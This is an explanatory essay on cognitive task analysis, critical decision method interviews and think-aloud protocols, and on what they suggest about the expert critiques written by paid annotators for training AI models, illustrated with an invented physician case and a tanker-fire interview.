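# Cognitive task analysis interviews and the expert critiques used to train AI

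## What do experts leave out when they are simply asked to explain?

Cognitive task analysis (CTA) is a family of methods, mostly interviews and structured observation, for finding out what knowledge, cues and decisions a skilled task requires. Psychologists developed it because experts often have trouble describing how they do their work, and have used it mainly to write training courses and design equipment. Companies that build large language models now face a similar difficulty when they pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to judge what the models write. The companies train and test later models on those judgments, but the explanation that comes with a judgment is often only a sentence or two long.

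Such work is paid annotation, in which people label, rate, correct or comment on material that a developer then uses to train or test a model. Annotation once meant mostly simple jobs, such as drawing boxes around motorcycles in photographs. According to Rutgers University's account of a 2026 study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol, a few large annotation firms now hire experts by the hour and sell what they produce to AI laboratories. Wolfe and Dangol studied public posts by five firms and their chief executives, along with 29 podcasts featuring those executives, so their study tells us more about how the firms describe their business than about what annotators do.

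In an invented but ordinary case, a physician reads a question about an elderly man with a urinary infection who already takes lisinopril for his blood pressure and spironolactone for his heart. She reads the model's answer, which recommends the antibiotic trimethoprim. All three drugs can raise blood potassium, and together they can raise it dangerously. The physician marks the answer as unsafe.

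She can give that verdict in several forms. A comparison records only which of two answers is better. A rubric lists scored criteria ("warns about high potassium, 5 points") that a person or another model can use to mark any answer to the same question. A critique is a written account of what is right or wrong in the model's answer, and it gives her the most room to describe how this particular case looked to her.

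The physician's critique might read, "Unsafe antibiotic for this patient; should have offered an alternative." That is correct and useful to a developer, but it leaves out part of her reasoning. Seeing the two older prescriptions together had put her on guard before she reached the antibiotic. She looked for a recent kidney test, which she would expect to see for a man on those drugs, and found no result in the question and no request for one in the answer. She also considered whether a three-day course might be short enough to be acceptable, and decided it was not.

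The pair of prescriptions is a cue, a feature that an expert uses to recognise what kind of case it is. Sieck, in *What is Cognitive Task Analysis?*, gives a real example from emergency medicine. Experienced paramedics could spot heart attack victims before the symptoms had fully appeared, from changes in skin tone, skin temperature, breathing and mental state. The missing kidney test is an anomaly, something that is present or absent contrary to what the expert expected. Absences are especially easy to overlook because nothing on the page indicates them. The physician's tacit judgment is whatever guided her decision but is missing from her own unprompted account of it.

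Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, note that studies have found both omissions and significant inaccuracies in experts' unaided explanations. Yates, Feldon and Clark, in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills for research*, put the omissions at about 70% of the decisions in a complex task. The inaccuracies are as worrying as the omissions, because an expert writing a critique can judge an answer correctly but misreport the reasons for that judgment.

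### Why a critique comes out thin

Experts leave things out partly because they have performed some steps thousands of times and now do them without attention, so they recall little about them. Nathan, Koedinger and Alibali (2001), in *Expert Blind Spot*, summarise research in which experts and novices reported their thoughts during a task. Novices, who worked deliberately and one step at a time, had better access to their memory of the steps than experts working in their own field. LearnLab's *Cognitive task analysis*, a reference page on research into learning, quotes the 1996 claim by Clark and Estes, two writers on training, that the "vast majority" of expert knowledge lies in automated procedures. Burge's *Knowledge Elicitation Tool Classification*, a catalogue of ways to get knowledge out of experts, warns that direct questioning runs into the same problem. If these sources are right,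 the most experienced annotators, presumably the ones a firm most wants, will have the greatest trouble saying what they noticed.

An expert may also remember a step but leave it out because it seems too obvious to mention. The nearest research concerns what Nathan and colleagues call the expert blind spot, the tendency of people with advanced knowledge of a subject to make wrong assumptions about how others learn it. Their main evidence comes from 105 teachers who ranked algebra problems from easiest to hardest for their students. Some problems asked for the result of a calculation and others for an unknown starting quantity, and each type appeared as a story, a sentence about numbers or an equation. Ninth-graders who had finished a year of algebra solved fewer than 30% of the equations and more than half of the verbal problems. The 39 high-school teachers expected the opposite, reasoning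 that equations were "pure math" while a story needed translating first. Their ranking bore no relation to the students' performance (a rank correlation of 0, where 1 is a perfect match). The ranking by the 30 middle-school teachers, who had studied less mathematics after leaving school, came fairly close, at 0.73.

Those two groups taught children of different ages and may have differed in more than their mathematics. Nathan and Petrosino's 2003 follow-up, *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, partly addresses that objection. Among 48 trainee teachers, those with more advanced knowledge of mathematics were more likely to think that students must master equations before they can solve story problems, regardless of their programme or what they planned to teach.

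Neither study counted what experts left out of an explanation, so the claim that experts omit details because they misjudge learners is an inference, though it seems a small one. A physician who thinks the potassium problem is obvious from the drug list has no reason to explain it. She may also know less about her reader than any teacher does about a student, since she may not know whether a model, an engineer or another physician will use what she writes.

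The last cause is how the work is set up, rather than anything in the expert's mind. The form may offer a small box under a rating scale, or the instructions may ask for a brief justification. A firm that counts finished items gives its annotators a reason to stop at the first sufficient remark, even if it pays by the hour. This is an inference from how such work can be arranged, not a measured result, and the effect must vary a good deal between projects.

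An interview could probably do a lot to correct the blind spot, because the expert has the knowledge and lacks only a reason to state it. Asking "What did you expect to find in this answer that was not there?" gives the expert that reason. A prepared question of this sort, aimed at one kind of omitted content, is called a probe. An interview would also make critiques less brief, but a bigger text box and more paid time might do that just as well. If an interview produces a longer critique, the cause may therefore be either the questions or the extra twenty minutes.

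Automatic steps are the hardest to recover. An interviewer can ask the physician what was on the screen when she first felt uneasy, and sometimes this will recover the cue. If the step left no memory, she may still give a sensible reason worked out on the spot, and neither she nor the interviewer could easily tell it from a real memory.

### Unsaid and unsayable

The best-known statement of this limit is the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that we can know more than we can tell. One of his examples was recognising a face. Most people can pick out an acquaintance in a crowd but can explain very little about how they do it.

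"Tacit" has since come to cover two kinds of knowledge that call for different treatment. One is knowledge the expert could state but hasn't, because nobody asked, it seemed obvious, or there was no room left to write it. The other is knowledge the expert cannot put into words, however good the question. The physician's tacit judgment could easily contain both. She can report the kidney test at once, but she may never be able to explain her faint sense that the answer "reads like a textbook."

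An expert's failure to explain a skill does not show whether the skill can be described. The standard example is sexing day-old chicks, where the differences are so slight that the skill seems to require long practice. In 1987 Biederman and Shiffrar analysed the visual demands of the task and, according to LearnLab, brought novices close to expert performance with a short piece of instruction. So someone could describe the skill, even if a practitioner's offhand account would not have done so. Other kinds of judgment may not be as easy to describe. A chick is either male or female, and anyone can check the answer later, whereas the faults in a legal memorandum or a treatment plan are more varied, and experts may disagree about them.

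For critiques, the practical upshot is that asking has a ceiling, and nobody can find its height by looking at what experts write unasked.

### From pilots to expert systems

The habit of asking about a particular case, instead of about the job in general, owes much to the American psychologist John Flanagan. According to a biographical article from SIOP, a professional society for industrial and organisational psychologists, he directed a project that involved interviewing US Army Air Corps pilots. His technique grew out of the wartime programme for selecting and classifying aircrew, and *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) set it out for general use. The investigator collects incidents, each an observable activity complete enough to support inferences about the person who performed it. By the time the paper appeared, Flanagan and others had used the technique to measure proficiency,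 design job procedures and draw up ethical standards for psychologists.

Flanagan's critical incident technique had weaknesses that would also affect any later interview about past cases. People forget incidents and favour recent ones, and memorable events reveal little about routine work. Flanagan's incidents were also records of behaviour, so they could show that a pilot had pulled up in time without showing what he had seen that made him do it.

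Interest in what the person had seen and thought grew partly out of computing. An expert system was a program that held a specialist's knowledge, often as if-then rules, and reasoned from the facts of a case to a conclusion, for example from symptoms to an infection. Bloomfield, of the Open University, wrote that eliciting and representing this knowledge could typically take months of intensive effort, largely because experts in long interviews found it hard to put what they knew into words. Builders called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. *Knowledge Acquisition*, a page on the website of Tom Gruber, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the problem, gives it as the main reason expert systems never became ubiquitous, but also points to competition from relational databases, which were far easier to build and maintain.

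Some people who worked on expert systems had less difficulty getting experts to explain their methods. *The nature of expertise and its elicitation for business expert systems*, a commentary with examples from the company Expertech, describes an informal experiment in which 18 general practitioners spent a weekend writing down how they diagnosed four routine but not trivial conditions. Once they concentrated on explicit rules, they concluded that they could agree on drafts. This suggests that the difficulty depends on the task and on the format of the question. It is weak evidence that the doctors used those rules, because they could agree on a respectable account of diagnosis and still diagnose some other way in practice. The review *First generation expert systems* (1988) found that system builders were too ready to trust such material, including textbooks and experts' own claims about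 how they solve problems.

Another response was to stop asking experts for reasons and derive rules from examples instead. Bloomfield examined the claim that machine induction could relieve the bottleneck, focusing on a program called Expert-Ease that worked this way. Training a model on comparisons is a similar bet on a far larger scale, that with enough verdicts the machine can find what lies behind them. Critiques are worth paying for only if they add something that verdicts alone would not provide, or would provide only in much greater numbers.

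CTA took shape over the same decades. *A Multi-Disciplinary Review of Knowledge Acquisition Methods* (Leu and Abbass, 2018) traces it back through the time-and-motion studies of the early twentieth century and dates the modern field from the 1970s, when much work had shifted from physical tasks to mental ones. *Determining automated skills* (Seamster, Redding and Kaempf, 1997) explains that older task analysis divided a job into behaviourally distinct tasks and listed the skills each required. CTA breaks those skills down into their cognitive components. Sieck cites a count of more than 100 types of CTA method in use. *Eliciting knowledge from experts* (Hoffman, Shadbolt and colleagues, 1995) groups the techniques for drawing out knowledge into analysis of the expert's usual tasks, interviews, and contrived tasks that expose reasoning without necessarily asking about it.

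In most accounts of the process, an elicitor (the person or program that asks the questions) draws material out of the expert, an analyst works through it for decisions, cues and goals, and someone then puts the findings into a form that others can use. Leu and Abbass trace attempts to automate the elicitor's role back to the 1990s. An annotator who types a critique into a box does all of this alone and in one pass, so no one else is there to notice that the kidney test never came up.

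Burge's catalogue lists "critiquing" as an elicitation method in which the expert evaluates an approach to a problem, much as a paid annotator evaluates a model's answer. Burge describes it as a way to check the results of earlier sessions with the expert. Paid annotation often has no earlier sessions, so the critique has to convey the expert's knowledge by itself. Whether it can convey more of that knowledge depends partly on whether better questions would get experts to put more of their judgment into the text, and partly on what a model can learn from text.

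## How does a critical decision interview work?

The critical decision method (CDM) is an interview that takes an expert through one real, non-routine incident several times, with set questions on each pass. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it in 1988 with Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco, according to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on his website. They were studying fireground commanders, the officers in charge at a fire, for the US Army Research Institute. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) describes it as a variant of Flanagan's critical incident technique. The CDM adds questions about what the expert saw and thought, which Flanagan's records of behaviour left out.

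Two guides agree on most of the procedure. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988) includes the interview guide that Klein's company used with city fire officers. *Cognitive Task Analysis: Eliciting Expert Cognition in Context* (Brown, Power and Gore, 2024) explains the method to management researchers and divides it into four passes, or "sweeps".

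### Deciding by recognition

The theory behind the probes helps explain them. Klein's fire officers rarely reported considering more than one option. They also rarely reported using the textbook method, in which a decision-maker lists every course of action, estimates the value and probability of each outcome, multiplies and adds these to get a total for each action, and picks the highest.

Klein and MacGregor explain this with the recognition-primed decision (RPD) model. An experienced commander recognises a fire as one of a type he knows. Once he knows the type, he also knows which cues to watch, what to expect next, which goals are realistic, and what action is typical. He considers that action first, and it is usually good enough.

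How much a commander checks his chosen action depends on the time he has and the difficulty of the case. One commander saw that a small fire in a laundry chute had spread through the top floor of an apartment building and simply called a second alarm. Another, leading a rescue team, knew what he wanted to do but pictured it once or twice before he gave the order. A third, who had to rescue an unconscious woman from an overpass, considered three options one at a time without comparing them side by side. He realised that the usual harness would not work, rejected another standard piece of equipment, then thought through a rescue with a ladder belt and went ahead with it.

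The model may also explain how an expert notices an anomaly. An expert who recognises a type of case knows what to expect, and so notices when something doesn't fit or is missing. This is how the physician noticed the absent kidney test. A student who did not recognise the drug combination would not expect the test, and so would not notice that it was missing.

If this is roughly how experts decide, "Why did you choose that over the alternatives?" is a poor opening question because it can lead the expert to make up a comparison that never took place. Asking what the situation looked like and what the expert expected to happen next should reveal more about how the expert made the judgment.

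Klein and his colleagues derived the model from the same series of interviews that it now helps to justify, so further interviews with probes designed around the model cannot independently confirm it. A commander who reports only one option may also have considered others and forgotten them. But the probes don't depend on every detail of the model. Asking what an expert noticed is useful even if some expert decisions don't begin with recognition.

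### Choosing an incident

Klein and MacGregor look for incidents between the routine and the novel, where experience made the difference and a less experienced person might have failed. In routine work, the expert's knowledge has become automatic, and interviewers can recover little of it by asking questions. A completely novel problem can show how someone reasons, but not much about what experience has taught them, because they are a novice at it too.

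Their guide asks the fire officer for the most recent incident that presented a challenge. An unusual risk to life or a departure from standard procedure is a good sign, and so is a mistake. They prefer incidents from the previous three months, although they found that memory for such events seemed quite good after a year or more, because people had thought about them and discussed them in the meantime. (Retelling can also tidy a story up, of course.)

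Brown and colleagues also require that the expert was the person making the decisions and that the expert's actions directly affected the outcome. The incident must also suit the research question. In a study of referrals to intensive care, for example, the interviewer asked hospital consultants to recall a difficult referral that medical specialties had disagreed about.

### Telling the story and checking it

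The expert then tells the whole story with as little interruption as possible. Fire officers started when the alarm came in and concentrated on their commands and critical decisions. Klein and MacGregor found that this established the interviewer as a listener rather than an interrogator and made the officers more cooperative. Brown and colleagues recommend ending by asking whether anything relevant happened before the story began or after it seemed to finish. Apart from the answers to those last questions, the account is close to an unprompted explanation. The interviewer can compare it with what the expert says later and use its gaps to decide where to probe.

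On the next pass, the interviewer warns the expert that the notes probably contain mistakes, then tells the story back from them. Together they correct it and build a timeline. Some interviewers use sticky notes so that the expert can change the order of events, and one asked emergency commanders to imagine a Hollywood film of the incident and pick out its key scenes. Klein and MacGregor nearly always had the expert draw a map as well.

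At this stage the interviewer asks plain questions, such as "What happened next?", "How long did that take?" and "What did you know by then?" The answers reveal steps the expert skipped, periods of waiting, and the order in which information arrived. Under the fireground guide, the interviewer marks any fact the officer did not know when it occurred and notes when he learned it, because an expert who knows how a case ended can easily come to believe he saw the ending coming.

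The interviewer also uses the timeline to identify decision points, which Klein and MacGregor define broadly as moments when someone could have taken a different course. The expert need not have thought of the alternative, which may be something only a less experienced officer would have tried. An expert who says "I just did the obvious thing" may therefore have passed a decision point without noticing a decision, and the interviewer can mark it and return to it.

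### The deepening pass

The expert now goes through the incident again, and the interviewer stops them at each decision point to ask questions. This is the longest and most demanding part of the interview. The questions below are adapted from the probes in the two guides, and most of the examples come from Klein and MacGregor's studies.

| Probe | A typical question | What it can bring out |
|---|---|---|
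| Cues | What were you looking at? | Perceptions that the expert used without mentioning, such as the colour of smoke as a sign of how hot a fire is |
| Missing information | What else would you have liked to know? | Absences, such as the position of enemy forces or, for the physician, a kidney test |
| Expectations | What did you think would happen next? | The forecast against which something later looked wrong |
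| Causal factors | What was driving events at this point? | Background knowledge, such as how the construction of a roof affects whether crews can safely stand on it |
| Goals | What were you trying to achieve? | Priorities, and the moment when one replaced another |
| Analogues | Did this remind you of an earlier case? | The source of a hunch |
| Options | What else did you consider, and why not do it? | Rejected actions and the reasons against them |

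In one of the better examples, the analogue probe revealed that a commander who ordered the crowd at a fire to move back had been remembering an earlier fire, in which a billboard crashed into the street after its supports burned away. The order alone looks like ordinary caution, but a trainee who knew about the memory would know to look up at whatever the fire might be weakening.

Interviewers choose which questions to ask at each decision point, and they can make up new ones as they go. Questions about errors draw out more kinds of knowledge than any other type, by Klein and MacGregor's count. An expert who admits a mistake can reveal what they failed to see, what they had assumed, and what kind of case they thought they were dealing with.

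They found it particularly difficult to obtain the critical cues for decisions that experts made by recognition, because the experts had less conscious access to them. The cues came more easily when there was less time pressure and some chance to deliberate. The CDM therefore works least well for the judgments that Klein designed it to recover. It can still recover more than simply asking "why?", but an expert who reports no cue when probed may still have used one.

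### What if?

In the last pass, the interviewer asks hypothetical questions, such as "What if you had waited ten minutes?" or "What might a less experienced person have done here, and where would they most likely have gone wrong?" Klein and MacGregor included such questions among their other probes, while Brown and colleagues give them a separate pass.

Klein's interviewers asked commanders at wildland fires what would have happened if they had not taken a particular action. The answers showed what the commanders had been expecting and why they had acted. An expert may leave out something he expected because he kept it from happening.

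The interviewer asks about novices to draw out things that seem too obvious to the expert to mention. In the study of intensive care referrals, the interviewer asked consultants how a novice might have behaved, what they would do differently with hindsight, and what advice they would give to someone in the same position. According to Brown and colleagues, the consultants often answered by describing mistakes they had seen less experienced doctors make in similar cases. To describe these mistakes, they had to say what the less experienced doctors had missed, which they might never have thought to explain otherwise.

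In these answers, the expert reasons about an imaginary case instead of recalling, however imperfectly, a real one. The answers may be useful for teaching, but they are weaker evidence than the rest of the interview about what guided the original decision.

### A tanker fire

Klein and MacGregor include one complete incident account from their fireground interviews. A tanker truck full of jet fuel had overturned and caught fire on a highway ramp during the morning rush hour, eighteen months before the interview. A chief with no experience of tanker fires took command.

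If asked only what happened, such a chief might say something like this (the wording is invented): "A tanker was burning on the ramp. I got the driver away, called for foam and put water on it. Then a storm sewer went up, so I called another alarm." This account is accurate, and another officer could probably follow it, but it shows little of the chief's judgment, just as "unsafe antibiotic" shows little of the physician's.

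The published account gives much more detail. The dispatcher had given the wrong location, and the chief ignored it when he saw black smoke rising from somewhere else. When he arrived, he saw that the tanker had split along its length, and he "breathed a sigh of relief" because he thought an explosion was less likely than if it had broken in half. He also saw a second tanker about fifty feet away. The flames were intense but burning straight up, so he expected little spread and worried instead about the truck's saddle tanks and other pockets of fuel. He would not let his crews advance until they had streams of water in place to protect them. When the sewer behind him exploded, he realised that burning fuel had entered the drains and that he could no longer manage the incident alone.

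Short accounts tend to leave out cues like the direction of the split. The chief could see from it that the fire was less likely to explode, while a new officer might notice only that the fire was enormous. Even this account doesn't explain how the chief, who had never fought a tanker fire, knew what the split meant. It also merges his first telling with his answers to the probes, so a reader can't tell which details the probes added.

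Analysts can turn an account like this into a situation assessment record. Klein (2020), in *Naturalistic Decision Making Tools*, calls it a situation awareness record and says it shows how the expert's cues and goals change during a case. Each new stage is either an elaboration, in which the goals become more specific, or a shift, in which the expert replaces the old goals with new ones. Under each stage, the analyst lists the decisions that followed from it. The record for the tanker fire might look like this. The coding is illustrative and is not Klein and MacGregor's.

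| Stage | Cues | Goals | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial assessment | A report of a tractor-trailer accident; black smoke away from the reported location | Find the fire | Follow the smoke |
| Elaboration | Tanker split lengthwise; second tanker nearby; driver reports a full load of jet fuel; flames burning straight up | Get people clear; protect crews; contain the fire | Call for foam, a rescue unit and police; hold crews back until protective water streams are in place |
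| Shift | Storm sewer explodes behind him | Deal with the tanker and hand over the rest | Call another alarm; give the sewers to the next chief |

A critique usually contains only the last column and perhaps one entry from the second. The record makes the missing entries easy to spot, so the format is worth borrowing even without running a full interview.

It also shows how much depends on the analyst. Another analyst could fairly call the sewer explosion an elaboration rather than a shift, because the chief kept working on the tanker. Klein and MacGregor describe their own analysis of decision points as largely inferential. Wong (2003), in *Critical Decision Method data analysis*, complains that the two key publications on the CDM give too little guidance on how to analyse the interviews, and proposes a more systematic way to collect and organise the interviews' themes.

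### Time, yield and trust

The fireground guide allows about two hours for an interview. Brown and colleagues describe a study of emergency commanders that collected more than 51 hours of interviews from 31 people, or about an hour and forty minutes each. Transcription and analysis take more time, as does preparation, because Brown and colleagues want the interviewer to know the field well enough to pass as a "quasi-expert". An interviewer who had never heard of spironolactone would struggle to ask the physician a good follow-up question.

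An interview's output depends on its purpose. Klein and MacGregor report that interviews with paramedics produced an inventory of heart-attack cues, which was being used as the basis for a training video. They also wrote brief case studies of data analysts' work for a sponsor who was considering an expert system to do the same work. After reading the case studies, the sponsor understood the work better and abandoned the project.

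The evidence for the method's accuracy is weaker. Klein and MacGregor say that experts were pleased with the accuracy of the finished accounts almost every time, and that some showed them to other people to explain how they thought. This is some evidence of accuracy, because an expert would probably object to a garbled account. But experts might be just as pleased with an account that makes their reasoning look neater than it was. A stronger test would have two interviewers separately question the same expert about the same incident, then have two analysts code each interview, to see how many cues and decision points matched.

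Brown and colleagues accept that people forget and may make up reasons to justify a decision. The checking pass gives experts a chance to correct their account, but the main answer Brown and colleagues give is that CTA is not meant to establish exactly what happened. That may be good enough for a study of how managers approach their work. A company training a model on an expert's reasons has more need to know whether the expert actually used them, and careful interviewing alone cannot establish that.

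A recording can at least help with forgetting. In *Getting Inside the Expert's Head*, White, Braund and colleagues (2018) fitted four trauma team leaders with eye-tracking glasses during ten real resuscitations. Within a week, each physician watched the video from his own point of view, with a marker showing where he had been looking, and talked through what he had been thinking. The sessions took 30 to 45 minutes. All four said the procedure helped uncover parts of their thinking they had been unconscious of. This is only their opinion, and the study had no comparison group, but a video could plausibly prompt memories that a question alone might not.

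### From a fire to a text box

Klein and his colleagues also interviewed experts who did not work in emergencies, such as design engineers, data analysts and computer programmers. *A Knowledge Elicitation Techniques for Educational Development*, a study from Bell Labs, used the CDM with programmers who were expert at debugging complex computer systems. It also describes the method's role in the research and critiques it.

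Debugging is probably closer to paid annotation than firefighting is, since programmers and annotators both look for faults in something that another person or a program has produced. As with a fire, an interviewer can build a timeline of work on a hard bug, because the programmer can spend days following false leads, running tests and changing her mind. A physician, by contrast, may need only a few minutes to judge a model's answer, and her view of it may change just once, when she reaches the word "trimethoprim".

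The content of the probes is easy to adapt. When Klein and MacGregor studied data analysts, they dropped the questions about sights and sounds and asked about conceptual patterns. The question "What made you uneasy?" works whether the cue is a column of smoke or, for a physician, a pair of drug names.

The incident is harder to replace. The physician knows the elderly man with the infection only from a few lines of text. She did not treat him, and after she marks the answer unsafe, nothing happens to him that could test her expectations. Klein and MacGregor linked their experts' good memories to vivid events, some with lives at stake, that people had gone over many times since. A physician who reviews forty answers in an afternoon is unlikely to talk about the last one afterward, so an interviewer who asked about it a week later would probably get a fresh judgment of the answer instead of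 a memory of the old one.

A CDM interviewer can spend two hours on one incident because someone selected it for the experience it demanded. Annotators judge whatever cases the developer gives them, and many of those may be routine. A firm could save the interviews for answers that experts found difficult or disagreed about, which would be closer to how Klein selected incidents.

Unlike a commander recalling a fire, a physician annotating an answer can look at it again while someone questions her, so the interview can rely less on memory. Klein and MacGregor also found cues easier to obtain when people had time to deliberate, as she usually does. Alternatively, an interviewer could run an ordinary CDM interview about one of her own patients, perhaps one whose potassium rose dangerously after a routine prescription. That case would have the stakes and development over time that annotation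 lacks, but the interview would produce an account of her practice, which someone would still have to connect to the answer on the screen.

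## What does thinking aloud capture, and does it change the judgment?

If the physician voices her thoughts while she reads the model's answer, she doesn't have to recall them later, which avoids most of the forgetting that affects interviews about past cases. The recording is a think-aloud protocol, a record of what a person says during a task after being told to voice their thoughts without explaining them.

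Psychologists distrusted thinking aloud for decades because it resembled introspection, in which trained observers described their own sensations and different laboratories reported contradictory findings. John Watson, the founder of behaviourism, rejected introspection but accepted thinking aloud. He published the first analysis of a think-aloud record in 1920, according to *Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement* (Ericsson, 1987).

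The modern think-aloud method rests on a theory that the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon proposed to separate trustworthy reports from guesswork. *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) was the first full statement of the theory, and their book *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993) expanded it.

### What passes through attention

According to the theory, people can report what they are attending to. Short-term memory holds perhaps four items at a time, and a person can say these aloud. Anything in long-term memory has to enter short-term memory before the person can report it, and a mental step that leaves nothing in short-term memory cannot be reported. For example, an adult who adds 3 and 4 retrieves 7 directly from memory and has no intermediate steps to report. When the same adult multiplies 17 by 45, they produce a carried 3 and an intermediate 315, and can report both.

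Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels of verbalisation by how much work it takes to turn a thought into words. At Level 1, people voice words or numbers that are already in their minds. At Level 2, they describe thoughts that are not yet in words, such as a mental image, which takes time but adds no new thoughts about the task. At Level 3, they select, infer or explain, and so must attend to things they would otherwise have ignored.

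Asking for reasons is a Level 3 request, but so are some requests that seem less intrusive. In a driving experiment that Ericsson and Simon use as an example, people had to report every traffic hazard they saw, so they had to keep checking whether what they had noticed counted as a hazard. By the same logic, telling a physician to "mention any warning signs as you read" would give her a second task, deciding what counts as a warning sign.

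The theory predicts that Levels 1 and 2 may slow people down but won't change the course of their thinking, while Level 3 may change it.

### Running and coding a session

Think-aloud instructions are meant to keep people from explaining. In a script for testing a railway website, from the University of Edinburgh's *Human Computer Interaction* materials, participants are asked to talk constantly from the moment they see the task. They are told not to plan or try to explain what they say, and to "act as if you were alone, speaking to yourself."

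People find it hard to think aloud without explaining themselves, especially students, who are used to explaining their work to a teacher. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, therefore recommend warm-up tasks such as multiplying 24 by 36 in one's head. If the person falls silent, the experimenter says only "keep talking", because asking "Why did you do that?" would prompt an explanation.

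Thinking aloud produces a rough record. Ericsson's example, from a person multiplying 36 by 24, includes "carry the 2", "144", "720" and finally "864". An analyst divides the transcript into segments, roughly one for each thought, and codes each one using a list of categories. The analyst also needs to work out beforehand how someone could do the task, because "carry the 2" means nothing to a reader who has never learned long multiplication.

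The physician's record might look like this. The words and codes are invented, and creatinine is a blood test of kidney function.

| Segment | Code |
|---|---|
| "Eighty-two, urine infection" | Reads the case |
| "Lisinopril, spironolactone... hm" | Cue |
| "Potassium" | Expectation |
| "Where's the creatinine?" | Search for information |
| "Not there" | Anomaly |
| "Trimethoprim. No." | Verdict |
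| "Three days, maybe" | Option considered |
| "No, still no" | Option rejected |

Her written critique contained only the verdict and a recommendation. The transcript contains more of her judgment, but most readers would need someone to explain the drugs before they could learn from it.

Coding what people say as they think aloud also takes judgment. Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *Tell Us What You Really Think*, recorded people answering short trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second. One participant said, "1st obviously. No actually . . . 2nd." A record of only the final answer would have missed the first one. Three raters coded whether each person had reconsidered an answer and whether they had voiced a reason for or against one. Their agreement was 0.59 for reconsidering and 0.43 for reasons, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement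 and 0 is the level expected by chance. Raters who didn't know the specialty would probably find it even harder to code a specialist thinking aloud about a drug list.

Recordings may be easier to collect than to code. For a second study, Byrd and colleagues recruited 102 paid participants online and recorded them through an audio survey platform, with no researcher present.

### Does talking change the work?

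Psychologists call a procedure reactive if it changes what it is meant to record. The main evidence on thinking aloud is *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants. Each study compared people who talked during a task with people who did the same task silently.

Plain thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, which is indistinguishable from zero. People told to describe or explain their thoughts and actions did better than the silent groups. Both kinds of talking tended to slow the work.

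The extra time that thinking aloud takes varies. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon describe, 40 people thought aloud while learning which features distinguished pairs of letters. They solved as many problems as 20 silent people but took about 50% longer. In a later analysis that Ericsson reports, people thinking aloud spoke in quick bursts and were silent for most of the session. Once the researchers subtracted the time spent talking, the two groups were equally fast.

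An average effect near zero can hide opposite effects on different tasks. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Thinking aloud raised their accuracy at choosing the better of two gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it at adding three-digit numbers by 14. It had no reliable effect on anagrams or a test of visual patterns.

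The result for addition fits Ericsson and Simon's theory, because they had warned that talking could disrupt a task that already fills short-term memory. The result for gambles fits less well, since the theory predicted no change there. Each figure comes from only six people per condition, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. Still, Russo and colleagues sensibly conclude that researchers should test for reactivity in each new task and not assume from theory that there is none.

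There are other exceptions. Fox and Charness (2010), in *How to gain eleven IQ points in ten minutes*, found that thinking aloud improved older adults' scores on a visual reasoning test. Mumma, Draguns and Seibel, in *Reactive effects of concurrent verbalization in person perception tasks*, found that it affected how people formed an impression of someone. Rating a model's answer is probably more like forming an impression than like adding numbers. The meta-analysis makes it reasonable to expect little change when an expert thinks aloud, but a new kind of annotation could be another exception.

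### A critique is an explanation

When the physician explains her verdict on a form, she is producing Level 3 verbalisation. She has to find reasons, put them in order and make them clear to someone else. Ericsson and Simon argue that these demands push people towards more orderly and rigorous strategies, because such strategies are easier to communicate. Her critique therefore differs from a think-aloud record, and may describe thinking she did only because she had to explain her verdict.

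Having to give reasons can change how well people solve a problem. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1962 study by Gagné and Smith that used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which people move disks between pegs. Participants who had to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions than the others did, and later solved a harder version in fewer moves and less time. In a follow-up, Wilder and Harvey told some people to state their reasons only to themselves, and those people improved as much as the ones who spoke.

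So the change in judgment seems to come from looking for reasons, whether or not anyone hears them. An annotation form that asks for a critique may therefore affect the verdict even if it asks for the verdict first. A physician who has filled in thirty such forms knows she will be asked for a critique, and may start composing her reasons as she reads.

Solving puzzles is very different from professional judgment, but one study that Ericsson and Simon discuss, by Baranowski, tested psychologists making clinical judgments. The psychologists judged two series of cases. For the second, one group worked silently as before, while the other had to verbalise, and an experimenter asked questions whenever a case seemed to need more explanation. The psychologists who explained took two or three times as long as those who worked silently.

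Their judgments also seemed to change. Researchers can fit an equation that predicts a person's judgments from the cues in each case. Equations fitted to one series predicted the other less well for the psychologists who had to explain their judgments than for those who didn't. This suggests that explaining changed how much weight they gave the cues. In their account, Ericsson and Simon do not say whether the new judgments were better or worse.

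Burge describes a similar problem with stopping experts at critical points to ask why they did something. The questions can distract them and cause mistakes, or lead them to second-guess their decisions.

Whether these effects are a problem depends on what the developer wants. The meta-analysis found that explaining usually helps, and a physician who has to justify her verdict may well catch an error she would have missed. A developer that wants the most accurate verdict should probably welcome the change. But if it wants to know what an experienced physician notices in the first ten seconds, the critique may instead describe a slower, more textbook-like procedure.

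### Jams and faces

Explaining can also make a judgment worse. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 college students rated brands of strawberry jam that experts had already rated. Some students first analysed why they liked or disliked each jam. Their ratings correlated with the experts' at about 0.11, compared with about 0.55 for the students who had not done this analysis. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, a teaching page about the study, reports Wilson and Schooler's interpretation that introspection probably drew attention to prominent but irrelevant features. For example, a student might start to care about lumps because they are easy to mention.

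In a second study, 243 students chose college courses. Some analysed their reasons, while others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating many attributes made the students' judgments more moderate, so that they distinguished less sharply between courses. Rubrics might have a similar effect because they also make a judge go through a list, although a good rubric gives more weight to the criteria that matter.

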